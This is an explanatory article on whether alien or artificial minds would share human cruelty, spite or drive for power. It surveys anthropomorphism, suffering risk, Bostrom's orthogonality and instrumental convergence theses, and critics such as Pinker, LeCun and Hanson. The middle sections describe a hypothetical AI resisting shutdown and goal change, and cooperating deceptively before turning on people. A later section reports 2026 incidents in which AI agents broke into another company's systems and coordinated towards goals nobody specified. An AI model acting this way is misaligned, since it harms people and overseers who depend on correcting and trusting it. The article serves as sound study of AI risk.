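# How human motives bias predictions about alien and artificial minds

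## Cruelty, spite, indifference and suffering risk: the distinctions the question needs

Any forecast of what an alien civilisation or a very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) would do depends on an assumption about what it would want. Humans are the main example of intelligent agents that forecasters can reason from, and human history includes torture, revenge and wars of conquest. Researchers in AI safety, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence and the ethics of the far future disagree about whether minds with a different origin would share the motives behind these acts. Some think cruelty is peculiar to humans and that most powerful minds would lack it, and some suspect the same of the drive for power. Others expect AI systems to inherit human motives from the human writing that developers train them on, or expect competition to make minds of any origin hostile. The answer matters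 for estimating how much suffering the future might hold, because a mind that wants others to suffer is dangerous in different ways from one that takes no notice of them.

### One event, several motives

Suppose an alien fleet, or a machine that has escaped its builders' control, destroys a city, and the survivors don't know why. The cause could be hatred of humans, enjoyment of their pain, revenge for an earlier injury, fear of what people might do later, competition for the city's land and metals, or a construction project whose planners never considered the inhabitants.

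On the day itself these explanations fit about equally well, but they imply different behavior afterwards. An attacker that hates people and wants them gone would kill quickly, take no prisoners and move on to the next city. One that enjoys others' suffering would have a reason to keep captives, and to keep them healthy enough to go on suffering. An avenger would look for those it holds responsible and might stop once it considers them punished enough. A frightened attacker would go for weapons and command posts, and might accept a surrender that removed the threat. One that came for resources would bargain wherever it would lose less by bargaining than by fighting. An indifferent attacker would neither hunt the survivors nor take care to spare them, so people would live until its works reached them.

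None of this conduct identifies a motive with certainty. A fleet that wants only metal may still kill everyone quickly because resistance slows the mining, and captives can be useful as hostages or experimental subjects. The list of motives is also incomplete. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011), a scenario analysis, separates unintentional from intentional harm. It then distinguishes selfish attackers, who fight for their own success, from attackers who follow a universalist ethics and strike to make the galaxy a better place. People could perhaps placate a universalist attacker by reforming their behaviour, but this would not satisfy a selfish one.

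*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* used a small laboratory version of the same puzzle, called the preemptive strike game. Two players each start with a sum of money, 1,500 yen in one version, and have a limited time, such as a minute, in which they can press a button. If neither presses, both keep all their money. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, makes the other player lose 1,000 yen, and removes that player's power to strike back, so the attacker ends with 1,400 yen and the victim with 500. A spiteful player would press to end up with more than the other, and a frightened player would press to avoid being the victim, so an observer who sees only the button press cannot tell which motive was behind it.

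A one-sided variant of the game separates fear from spite. The other player cannot attack, so participants have no reason to attack out of fear but as much reason as before to attack out of spite. In *War or Peace?*, American participants rated how likely they would be to attack in a hypothetical game of this kind. Their answers averaged 2.14 against a Chinese opponent and 1.86 against a Japanese one, well below the scale's neutral point of 4, and the researchers concluded that fear was the main driver of preemptive attacks. These answers are weak evidence about spite, because the question was hypothetical, people may not want to admit to spite, and a low average can hide a spiteful minority. Removing the threat to see whether the wish to attack disappears is still a sound method. Nobody can run that test on an alien civilisation, so forecasters guess at its motives.

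### Anthropomorphism and projection

Reading human traits into other things is usually called anthropomorphism. *On seeing human* (2007), a theory paper in psychology, describes it as a tendency to attribute humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions to the behaviour of nonhuman agents, real or imagined. The definition therefore covers motives as well as feelings, and agents that nobody has met.

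Writers differ on whether the word "anthropomorphism" implies a mistake. Dacey (2016), in *Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias*, distinguishes three uses. Some authors mean an error, typically overestimating an animal's intelligence. Others mean a belief, true or false, that an animal has some characteristically human trait. Dacey prefers a third use, the process of coming to understand other minds by analogy with our own, whatever conclusion results. If the word means an error, a critic who calls a forecast about aliens or AI anthropomorphic assumes what they ought to show. In the neutral sense, anthropomorphism is ascribing human traits, feelings or motives to something that is not human, rightly or wrongly.

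Projection is narrower than anthropomorphism in the broad sense. It means predicting another mind's motives from one's own, or from human motives in general, without evidence that the other mind shares them. Dacey gives the example of a 1961 photograph of the chimpanzee Ham on the way to the capsule that would carry him into space. Ham seems to be grinning with excitement or pride, but in chimpanzees that expression is a "fear grin". A viewer who thinks Ham is happy is projecting, because they are applying a rule for human faces without evidence that it works for his. Thinking he is frightened is still anthropomorphism in the broad sense, since it ascribes a feeling to an animal, but it is based on what observers know about chimpanzees. Dacey adds that the grin still looks happy even to people who know what it means.

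Ham's case also shows that people can project pleasant motives and feelings as well as unpleasant ones. People who expect wise alien benefactors may be projecting as much as people who expect conquerors, so the bias has no fixed direction. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (Phillips and de Visser, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves away as a person approaches. One observer may conclude that the robot is frightened and another that it is politely giving way, but the movement alone supports neither conclusion.

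The complaint that somebody is "just projecting" confuses three questions that need different kinds of evidence. The first is whether people project human motives onto other minds, which experiments on human judgment can address. The second is whether the alien or machine actually lacks the projected motive. Studies of forecasters cannot settle this, because someone who predicts an attack only because people would attack may still be right. The third is whether the error matters, which depends on what the forecast is for. An official deciding whether to evacuate the next city may give the same order whether the attacker is hateful or indifferent, but a negotiator deciding whether to offer terms must treat the two differently.

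In *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis*, Andrews and Huss (2014) argue that animal psychologists should not treat human-like explanations as suspect by default. They coin the word "anthropectomy", from the Greek for "human" and "to cut out", for the mistake of denying an animal a human trait that it has. Psychologists would often rather miss a real effect than report a false one, but Andrews and Huss hold that this preference does not justify taking more care to avoid anthropomorphic errors than anthropectic ones. The same argument counts against any rule that forecasters should exclude human motives from their predictions about aliens and AI until someone proves that those motives are present.

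### Sadism, spite and indifference

In ordinary speech, "cruelty" covers both wanting others to suffer and making them suffer for some other reason. The literature on suffering risks needs to distinguish the two. *Understanding Sadism* (Buhler 2025) defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for there to be more suffering, at least in some context. "Intrinsic" means that the agent wants the suffering for its own sake. The preference may be unconditional or may depend on a belief, such as the belief that the victim deserves it.

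Buhler's definition is wider than the familiar one in that it does not require pleasure. Under it, a person who thinks a criminal ought to suffer, works to bring that about and finds the result fair has a sadistic preference, even if they don't enjoy it. This makes the definition easier to apply to a machine or an alien, since we don't need to know whether such a mind feels pleasure.

The definition is stricter in another respect, because it excludes conduct that merely looks sadistic. Buhler's example is the bullfight, in which a bull charges again and again without success and is then stabbed to death. A lack of empathy for the bull, together with a taste for impressive spectacle, could fully explain the spectators' enjoyment, which many animal advocates call sadistic. Only a sadistic spectator would enjoy the event less if the bull felt no pain. Buhler finds the same ambiguity in the questionnaires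 psychologists use to measure sadism, since someone who agrees with "Watching a fist-fight excites me" may like fights but not injury. Similarly, he says that a cat toying with a bird probably has no interest in the bird's suffering as such.

Buhler argues that real sadism exists in humans because some acts are hard to explain by any other motive. He lists people who send flashing images to strangers with epilepsy in the hope of causing a seizure, and players of online games who harass others just to frustrate them. He also cites survey respondents who agree that they have hurt people for their own enjoyment. The inference is reasonable, but it is weaker where status, boredom or the pleasure of control could also explain the behaviour.

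Spite resembles sadism but has a different object. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. The spite may be directed at others in general, at those the agent believes have wronged it, or at members of a particular group. This definition excludes punishment that serves only to deter. Two agents may therefore carry out the same reprisal, one from spite and the other to deter, but the second would stop if the reprisal no longer deterred anyone.

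A sadist cares about what the victim feels, whereas a spiteful agent cares about whether the victim gets what it wants. In a companion essay, *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, Buhler proposes some signs of sadism without spite. Such a sadist would be content to hurt someone who consents to the pain, would have no interest in thwarting a machine it believed had preferences but no feelings, and would want to witness the suffering or otherwise make sure of it. Spite without sadism is also conceivable. Someone who secretly burns a dead rival's manuscripts defeats the rival's wishes but hurts nobody. The two often overlap in people, as in Buhler's example of someone who eats more meat in front of a vegetarian to enjoy the vegetarian's distress.

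Spite also makes an agent more willing to risk war, even if it has no interest in pain. Macé and colleagues point out that a spiteful agent finds a destructive conflict less bad because it counts the other side's losses in its favour. Suppose two powers dispute resources worth 100 units. They can split them equally, or they can fight a war that each has an even chance of winning and that destroys 40 units, leaving 60 to the winner. An agent that cares only about its own share expects 50 from the split and 30 from the war, so war is worse by 20. If the agent also counts each unit its rival receives as half a unit lost to itself, the split is worth 50 − 25 = 25 and the war 30 − 15 = 15, a difference of only 10. This agent still prefers the equal split to war, but it will accept a greater risk of war to try for a better split. Macé and colleagues also describe ways that training an AI system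 could select for spite.

Indifference means giving another being's welfare no weight, for or against. An indifferent agent can still do enormous harm, and its victims may find it hard to tell indifference from malice. One way to distinguish the two is by what the agent would sacrifice to change how much its victims suffer. A sadist would give something up to make a process more painful, while an indifferent agent would give up nothing to make it more or less painful. An agent with slight concern for others would make a small sacrifice to spare them but not a large one, so when sparing them requires a large sacrifice, it acts the same way as an indifferent agent.

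### Suffering risk

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all that has occurred on Earth. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, writes that factory farming plausibly caused a large fraction of all suffering in history; by 2020 the meat industry was killing about 70 billion land animals a year. Even this falls short of the definition in Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018), which requires suffering to exceed its present amount by several orders of magnitude, or at least a factor of thousands or so.

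Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. He offers his examples as informed guesses and does not claim that they are the most likely cases. Agential s-risks arise when an agent causes harm on purpose. For example, hatred between religious or political groups could grow into a desire to hurt the other side as much as possible, and advanced technology could provide more ways to do it. Incidental s-risks are by-products of some other aim. An advanced AI system might run vast numbers of simulations to learn about human psychology, and if the simulated minds could suffer, the simulations would cause suffering that nobody wanted. Baumann counts harm as incidental whether the agents are indifferent to it or would prefer a painless method but will not make the sacrifices it requires.

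Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. Baumann's example is the hunger, disease and predation that wild animals endure, which would be one if such lives were common on many planets. The classification depends on the cause, so the same suffering would be an incidental s-risk if human settlers had brought the wildlife there.

These categories do not match the motives one to one. Sadism on a large enough scale would produce an agential s-risk, but so could a war in which neither side enjoys the other's suffering. DiGiovanni describes AI systems with conflicting goals that fail to reach a compromise and deliberately inflict harm as a tactic, even though none of them values the harm for itself. A hostage-taker has the same kind of instrumental motive when he carries out a threat so that others will believe the next one. Spite leads to an s-risk only where thwarting others also makes them suffer.

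## The view that cruelty is a human trait and most powerful minds would be indifferent

According to one influential view, people who imagine a hateful machine are wrong about its motive. Sadism needs specific mental mechanisms, which humans evolved for reasons particular to their history. A mind with another origin would lack these mechanisms unless something else put them there. It could still kill everyone, either because people were in its way or because it could use the matter they are made of.

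Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to develop this view. Yudkowsky (2006) drafted an early version as a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), and Bostrom (2012) stated the view's two central theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argued for it again in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and in a long set of online answers to readers. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who wrote a critique of the book, regard it as the closest thing to a canonical argument for AI doom.

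### The space of possible minds

Bostrom asks his readers to imagine a space that contains every possible mind, in which human minds form a small, tight cluster. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the television comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different personalities only because we judge the difference by comparison with other people. Somebody who saw their brains side by side might not be able to tell whose was whose.

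Yudkowsky describes a similar map, with all humans in one tiny circle, all biological life in a larger but still tiny circle, and minds in general filling the rest. He thinks two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. In a separate post, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, he says that asking what "AIs" will do is a trick question, because AIs need not have anything in common, whereas humans share a brain architecture.

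He uses genetics to explain why humans are so alike. Suppose a complex adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each gene, independently of the others. Only one individual in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, would then have the complete adaptation. A gene that is useful only alongside nine others gives no reliable advantage until those others are common, so complex adaptations have to be nearly universal in a sexually reproducing species. People differ in the details but share the basic adaptations, including anger, fear and disgust, and pay them little attention because everyone has them.

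People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because their brains are similar. Yudkowsky argues that people do the same with minds that aren't similar, without noticing. His best-known example is the cover art of old science fiction magazines, on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably saw the woman as attractive in herself and never asked whether a giant insect would find her attractive. If someone objects, the artist may answer that an advanced insect would discover that soft skin is nicer than a hard shell and re-engineer its tastes. Yudkowsky calls this a "fallacy-at-one-remove", because an insect that likes shells has no reason to want to like skin.

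He also cites a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil. Participants said that God could be in several places and attend to several things at once, but when they retold stories about God, they described a being who was in one place and did one task after another. Another group made the same mistake, though less strongly, about a fictional supercomputer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered the whole Earth. This is decent evidence that people humanise other minds even when this contradicts their stated beliefs. But the experiment concerned location and attention, so it doesn't show that people also ascribe cruelty in this way.

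### Where kindness and cruelty come from

Yudkowsky and Soares explain kindness in more detail than any other human motive, in *Human Values Are Contingent*, one of the online answers. They guess that early humans used their own brains to model other people's because they needed to know who was a friend and who was about to betray them. In this account, people came to feel some of what they imagined others feeling, which is why a person winces on seeing a rock land on someone else's toe. Friendship, romantic love and family love later blurred into a more general goodwill. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the true story to be more complicated.

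An AI cannot take the same shortcut, because it has no toes or pain signals and doesn't start out with a humanlike brain to use as a model. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network in small steps to reduce its errors, has to build a model of people from scratch. The result may correctly predict that a stubbed toe hurts without anything that resembles a wince. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to robot arms. A metal arm with an electric motor does the same work as a biological arm without soft skin or blood, though someone who had seen only biological arms might think that any arm needs both.

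The same argument applies to cruelty. A sadist in Buhler's sense must want the victim to suffer, and knowing that the victim suffers doesn't create that wish, so it must have another source. In humans there are plausible sources. Bostrom mentions resentment of free-riders as a motive that an intelligent social species might have, and resenting cheats could easily lead to wanting them to suffer, though this is conjecture. A machine that never depended on a group for its survival has no such history. In another online answer, *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, Yudkowsky and Soares accordingly reject the idea that AIs will turn on humanity out of vengeance for unpaid work, calling it anthropomorphism even though it seems to support their side.

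The case for indifference is weaker for aliens than for machines. Bostrom points out that an alien would presumably have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury, predators and offspring, and a social alien might also have in-group loyalty and care about its reputation. Yudkowsky and Soares still think that kindness to outsiders could be rare. They imagine a species that was good at mathematics before it formed large groups, and whose members evolved to favour relatives who share 50 percent of their ancestry over those who share 12.5 percent. Such a species might never develop fellow feeling that can extend to everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 percent of alien species cared about beings like us, though they think kindness is still much likelier in an alien society than in an AI. But if evolving in groups makes kindness more likely, it should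 make grudges and revenge more likely too.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He calls intelligence and final goals orthogonal, like the axes of a graph, because an agent's position on one doesn't determine its position on the other. Some people expect a sufficiently intelligent mind to see that certain goals are stupid or wicked and give them up, but on Bostrom's view it need not. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that wants to be stupid and can alter itself may not stay intelligent for long.

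The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every truth about what is good and still have no wish to do it. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis can survive even if Hume was wrong, because a mind might have another desire strong enough to override any motivation its moral beliefs gave it. He also borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. His preference may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning his life around it.

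*Orthogonality*, another of the online answers, illustrates the point with a species of intelligent birds that evolved to feel that a nest should hold a prime number of stones, so that to them thirteen is correct and nine is incorrect. An alien with no interest in nests isn't mistaken about the number thirteen, and no amount of extra intelligence would lead it to start collecting stones.

When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which of these claims he denied, Caplan accepted at least that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of the statement too full of jargon to judge (Caplan 2016). But the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* explains that the space of possible designs includes both AIs that make paperclips and AIs that are nice, and that this tells us nothing about which kind people will want to build.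 By the same reasoning, the space includes sadistic AIs. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses advocates of sliding from the claim that an unfriendly AI is possible to the claim that it is likely. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, beginning with the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Orthogonality thus undermines any inference from high intelligence to kindness or to malice, but it gives no reason to think indifference is more common than either.

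### Harm without hatred

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, explains why an indifferent mind could still be deadly. Some means are useful for almost any end, so agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

The standard illustration is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can make more of them if it still exists next year, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. It also has a reason to stop its owners from changing its goal to making staples, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Greater intelligence, better factories, and more metal and energy would all raise its output. People matter to its plans because they could switch it off or build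 a rival, and because their bodies, farms and cities contain matter and energy that could go into paperclips. In the summary that Caplan quotes, Yudkowsky writes that "an AI doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you". In this case, the machine has a reason to harm people because it would make fewer paperclips if it left them alive.

A modest goal doesn't necessarily remove the danger. Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could check the count, check it again, and build more equipment for further checks. Each check is less useful than the one before, but if using resources has no downside for the machine and it has no other use for them, it has no reason to stop.

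Bostrom avoids the word "drive" for this behaviour, which might look like greed or ambition, because he worries that the word suggests a felt urge. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had used it in earlier writing about the idea. Bostrom notes that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Friendly behaviour could be just as instrumental. The machine might cooperate with people for years because cooperation produced more paperclips, then turn on them as soon as it expected to make more without them. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if such systems use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about us, "we tend to die as a side effect". The paperclip machine would not accept even one fewer paperclip to make those deaths more or less painful.

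Bostrom is more cautious than the example may suggest. An agent without easy ways of gathering resources may not find expansion worth the effort. The presence of other powerful agents complicates the reasoning in ways that he says nobody fully understands.

### Anthropomorphic optimism

Yudkowsky's essay *Anthropomorphic Optimism* warns against the kind of reasoning that leads people to expect a clever machine to find some decent arrangement, such as trading with people or leaving them the Earth and taking the other planets. His example is a group of biologists who, before 1966, believed that predators would limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. The biologist Michael J. Wade later used flour beetles in the laboratory to create the rare conditions under which selection acts on whole groups. The adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, instead of holding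 back from breeding.

Yudkowsky thinks the biologists missed this possibility because of how human brains search for solutions. A tribe that expects a famine might agree on one child per couple. Nobody would suggest that everyone have as many children as possible and then eat each other's daughters, because human brains don't generate options that people would find so repellent. Evolution isn't limited in this way. The biologists had in effect ranked the possible outcomes by their own preferences and predicted one near the top. Yudkowsky adds that telling people that evolution doesn't reason like a human seldom helps, because they keep their conclusion and look for a new argument that evolution would favour it anyway.

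A forecaster who stops expecting hatred from a machine and starts expecting mercy is still attributing a human motive to it. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point in *Resources for Chapter 5*, arguing that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so a machine that doesn't care about them has little reason to keep them. The beetle example is a reason to distrust predictions based on human motives, but it can't tell us what an AI will do, because language models are trained on human writing, including many proposals for avoiding famine, and evolution had no such input.

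### The complexity argument

A forecaster needs a reason to think that indifferent minds are more likely than kind or cruel ones. One argument starts from how much information it takes to specify a goal. Each goal can be treated as a computer program that ranks outcomes, and its complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that ranking. A simplicity prior, a mathematical form of Occam's razor, gives a goal that needs *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, which is the chance of producing that exact program by tossing a coin for each bit. Each additional bit therefore halves the weight.

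Some goals look short. Bostrom mentions calculating the digits of pi and counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and he thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a goal of this sort than one with humanlike values. A goal that involves tormenting particular minds looks longer. Its program has to define a mind, define suffering and pick out the victims. Suppose this takes 200 more bits than the simple goal, which is only 25 bytes, or about as much as 25 typed characters. The torment goal is then less probable than the simple one by a factor of

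2⁻²⁰⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶¹.

Even if the simple goal were certain to beat every other rival, the torment goal would have a probability of about 6 in 10⁶¹, the same as the chance of tossing 200 heads in a row. A real definition of suffering might well need far more than 200 bits, which would make the probability even smaller.

The calculation is correct, but it depends on several assumptions. It covers one torment goal, and there could be many, though even a trillion would raise the total only to about 6 in 10⁴⁹.

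The choice of programming language matters much more. In a language with no built-in concepts, "human" and "suffering" take many bits to define, but a mind that already has these concepts can point to them. If it has about a million concepts, pointing to one takes 20 bits, so "paperclips" takes 20 bits and "human suffering" takes 40. The difference between the goals falls from 200 bits to 20, and the torment goal becomes about a million times less likely than the paperclip goal instead of 10⁶⁰ times.

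The argument also assumes that goals arise as if by coin tosses, and a forecaster can't be certain enough of that to rely on the final figure. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that goals arise in some other way, and that this other way produces a tormentor one time in a thousand. The overall probability is then at least one in a billion, which is more than 10⁵⁰ times the original estimate.

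The complexity penalty also applies to kindness. A goal of making particular minds flourish must include a definition of minds and a way to pick some out, just as a goal of tormenting them must. The argument therefore favours indifference over both kindness and cruelty, and anything that makes humans easy to specify weakens the case against each.

### Goals that come from training

The main objection to this view is that developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. They try to build systems that serve people, and they train them on a vast amount of human writing, which is full of human motives. Bostrom himself says that people might predict a machine's goals from what competent designers intend, or from a human template if engineers copied a particular brain, although he warns that copying could corrupt the original's values. Training gives a language model plenty of information about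 what people want, even though the model isn't a copy of a brain. Bostrom's remark that simple goals would be easier to build also applies better to a programmer who writes a goal by hand than to a developer who trains a network and then has to find out what it learned.

Defenders of the view reply that their argument doesn't require goals to be random. A commenter on the post *orthogonality is expensive*, who does not necessarily endorse the argument, describes a system that starts with a useful goal, which shifts slightly as the system becomes more intelligent. The commenter compares goals compatible with human life to a thin thread running through a space with an enormous number of dimensions, so almost any shift leads off the thread.

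In a parable by Soares, which he and Yudkowsky reprint in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a system trained to predict text becomes superintelligent, burns everyone for fuel and fills galaxies with puppet shows. The puppets are vaguely human-shaped and perform dances that satisfy drives left over from the system's training, but they feel nothing and have no audience. The system's goal came from human data but has nothing to do with human welfare. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* describes a less extreme case, in which a machine has every human value except the taste for novelty and so repeats the same "best" day forever.

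In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the general argument behind such examples. Two standards can agree closely in ordinary cases but disagree in extreme ones. If a powerful optimiser searches a huge range of possibilities for the outcome that scores highest on a slightly wrong standard, that outcome may be no better by the right standard than one picked at random. "Paperclips" here means any such worthless outcome. Carlsmith doubts that the argument is complete, because it needs to explain when and why the two standards disagree. It also isn't limited to machines. People's values differ too, so the same reasoning might imply that most humans are paperclip maximisers from each other's point of view. Carlsmith thinks that many people, given that much power, would produce something much better than paperclips.

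Even if the reply succeeds, it supports only part of the original view. It gives a reason to expect that a trained goal will be strange and probably bad for people, but a machine whose strange goal involves people is not indifferent to them in the way the paperclip machine is. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to conceding this. In one of their examples of how a machine might care "a little" about humans, it grants people's wishes for spite and vengeance along with their nobler ones, and fills the world with pain. They also say that an AI that absorbed preferences from its surroundings, without any bias towards those people speak well of, would care about Hell about as much as about Heaven. They offer these as illustrations and expect something weirder. Still, once training has put people into a machine's goals, the 200-bit penalty gives no protection against cruelty. The forecast then depends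 on which human motives training passes on, and researchers can study that in existing models.

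## The view that the expected drive for power is itself a projection

Yudkowsky and Soares say that people who expect a vengeful machine are anthropomorphizing, and several critics make the same accusation against forecasts like theirs. A machine that seizes the world's resources and gets rid of its rivals behaves much like a human conqueror, and the critics suspect that this is where forecasters got the idea. According to *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI safety advocates still widely agree that an artificial superintelligence would be both capable of world domination and inclined towards it.

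### Intelligence without ambition

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2015 that AI takeover stories "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He was answering a question about machines that think, which the website Edge had put to its contributors. Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, quotes this answer along with Pinker's suggestion that AI might just as well develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to kill innocents. Taken literally, this suggestion still models AI on humans, but it illustrates that intelligent individuals differ in their desire for dominance even within one species.

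Pinker makes the full argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and being smart is not the same as wanting something. Human intelligence came out of natural selection, a competitive process, so human reasoning comes bundled with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources. Pinker thinks people mistake this bundle for the nature of intelligence itself. He still objected to the idea of a tool with an "alpha-male lust for domination" in his 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*.

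The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun make a similar argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social rank and so have offspring. Natural selection also gave animals an instinct to survive. AI systems never went through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun expect them to lack that instinct and to serve whatever goals people set.

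Zador and LeCun write that if we had descended from elephants, we might associate intelligence with cooperation. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males fight because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. A few species can't establish a general rule, but they show that a clever animal can lack interest in rank. Such an animal can still have a use for power, since an elephant that never fights for rank still needs to reach water when others want it.

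LeCun has not changed his mind. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the OpenAI agents that had hacked the AI company Hugging Face that July were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and he blamed badly designed test environments. In Seoul on October 12, 2026, according to Park Ji-eun (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that progress would be too gradual for a superhuman machine to appear suddenly and rule. His explanation of the hacking doesn't require the agents to want power, but it implies that an agent may break into another company's systems while carrying out an assigned task, which is close to what his opponents fear. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, disagrees even about the assigned tasks, writing in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating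 and coordinating?* that agents in that year's incidents had coordinated towards goals nobody had specified.

The science writer Amanda Gefter extends the charge of projection beyond dominance. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), she argues that stories about AI wanting to survive and commandeering resources reveal more about us than about language models. But Bostrom expects almost any goal-seeking agent to want survival and resources as means to its goals, for reasons unrelated to primates. A critic who calls that expectation a projection too has to argue that the idea of a goal-seeking agent is itself partly modeled on humans.

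### The rational agent as an idealised human

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI and nanotechnology, claims to have found this projection in the rational-agent model used in economics and decision theory. A rational agent has one point of view, carries out one sequence of actions, and picks each action to bring about the outcomes it prefers. Drexler points out that theorists invented this model as an idealised picture of a human actor. A forecaster who imagines an AI without anger or pride, but still as a rational agent, is therefore still basing it largely on a human.

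Drexler argues that animals fit the model fairly well because evolution selected for single bodies that had to survive to reproduce. Nothing comparable forces AI systems to fit it, although people could build them that way. He complains that AI safety research, and more recently research on AI welfare, treats this possibility as inevitable and neglects other ways to organise intelligence. For example, an engineering firm could use one system to propose bridge designs and another to look for flaws in them, while its staff chose which bridge to build. Neither system would need a goal that outlasted its task.

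The human origin of the model doesn't make it wrong about machines. Robin Hanson, an economist who is also sceptical of AI doom, draws the opposite lesson from the same theory. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he writes that most economic theory describes the abstract agents of game theory, who always make the best possible move, so he expects it to apply to AIs even if they differ greatly from us. Whether the model fits depends on what developers build, and LeCun's own plans are a problem for the critics because the systems he wants are essentially rational agents. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain, and he wants systems that take a desired state of the world and work out a sequence of actions to reach it. He relies on guardrails built into the objectives, which would make such systems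 safe by construction, according to the summary of his view in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*.

### Fear of strangers and of descendants

Pinker thinks forecasters make AI too much like us, but Hanson's main charge is that they make it too foreign. He calls this "othering", marking out a group for suspicion or exclusion because it seems dangerously different. He thinks some of the fear of AI is prejudice against metal minds, and some is fear of change, made worse by ignorance of what future AIs will be like.

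A person can make both mistakes at once, as people do when they see a neighbouring tribe as both utterly foreign and greedy for conquest. But the mistakes need opposite corrections. Pinker would remove human motives from the forecast, while Hanson would add some, because he expects developers to design AIs to think and act roughly like humans so that they fit into human jobs. If Hanson is right, the AIs might also acquire human ambition.

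Hanson's *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, written after he had recorded conversations about AI risk with more than a dozen people, offers some evidence of bias. Those who felt most partial to humans also tended to see AIs as more selfish, more deceptive and better able to coordinate a revolt. Hanson says these correlations would be puzzling unless partiality were driving the opinions. Another possible explanation is that somebody persuaded by a single argument, such as Yudkowsky's about alien goals, would arrive at most of these beliefs together. Hanson allows that causation can run both ways.

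Hanson also compares AI with our own descendants in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*. He assumes that human culture is very malleable, that it has changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold within a century or so. On these assumptions, our descendants may soon hold values we would find strange, and some of them may become more powerful than us within our lifetimes. He asks why this prospect should be so much worse when the descendants are machines. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) uses the comparison to criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He argues that if nobody can predict what a mind will want once it leaves the conditions that shaped it, we have the same reason to fear any changed descendants, including human ones.

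Carlsmith (2024), *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, replies that Yudkowsky's view is not simple prejudice. Yudkowsky and those who agree with him are willing to care about the welfare of AIs and don't mind what their minds are made of. Carlsmith also argues that some differences justify fear. If Bob likes murder and you don't, it is reasonable to worry when Bob gains power. The dispute is therefore about whether AIs will differ from us in ways that justify fear, and Carlsmith thinks Hanson doesn't argue enough for his view that they won't. Training an AI to fit into the human economy does not guarantee that it will have human values.

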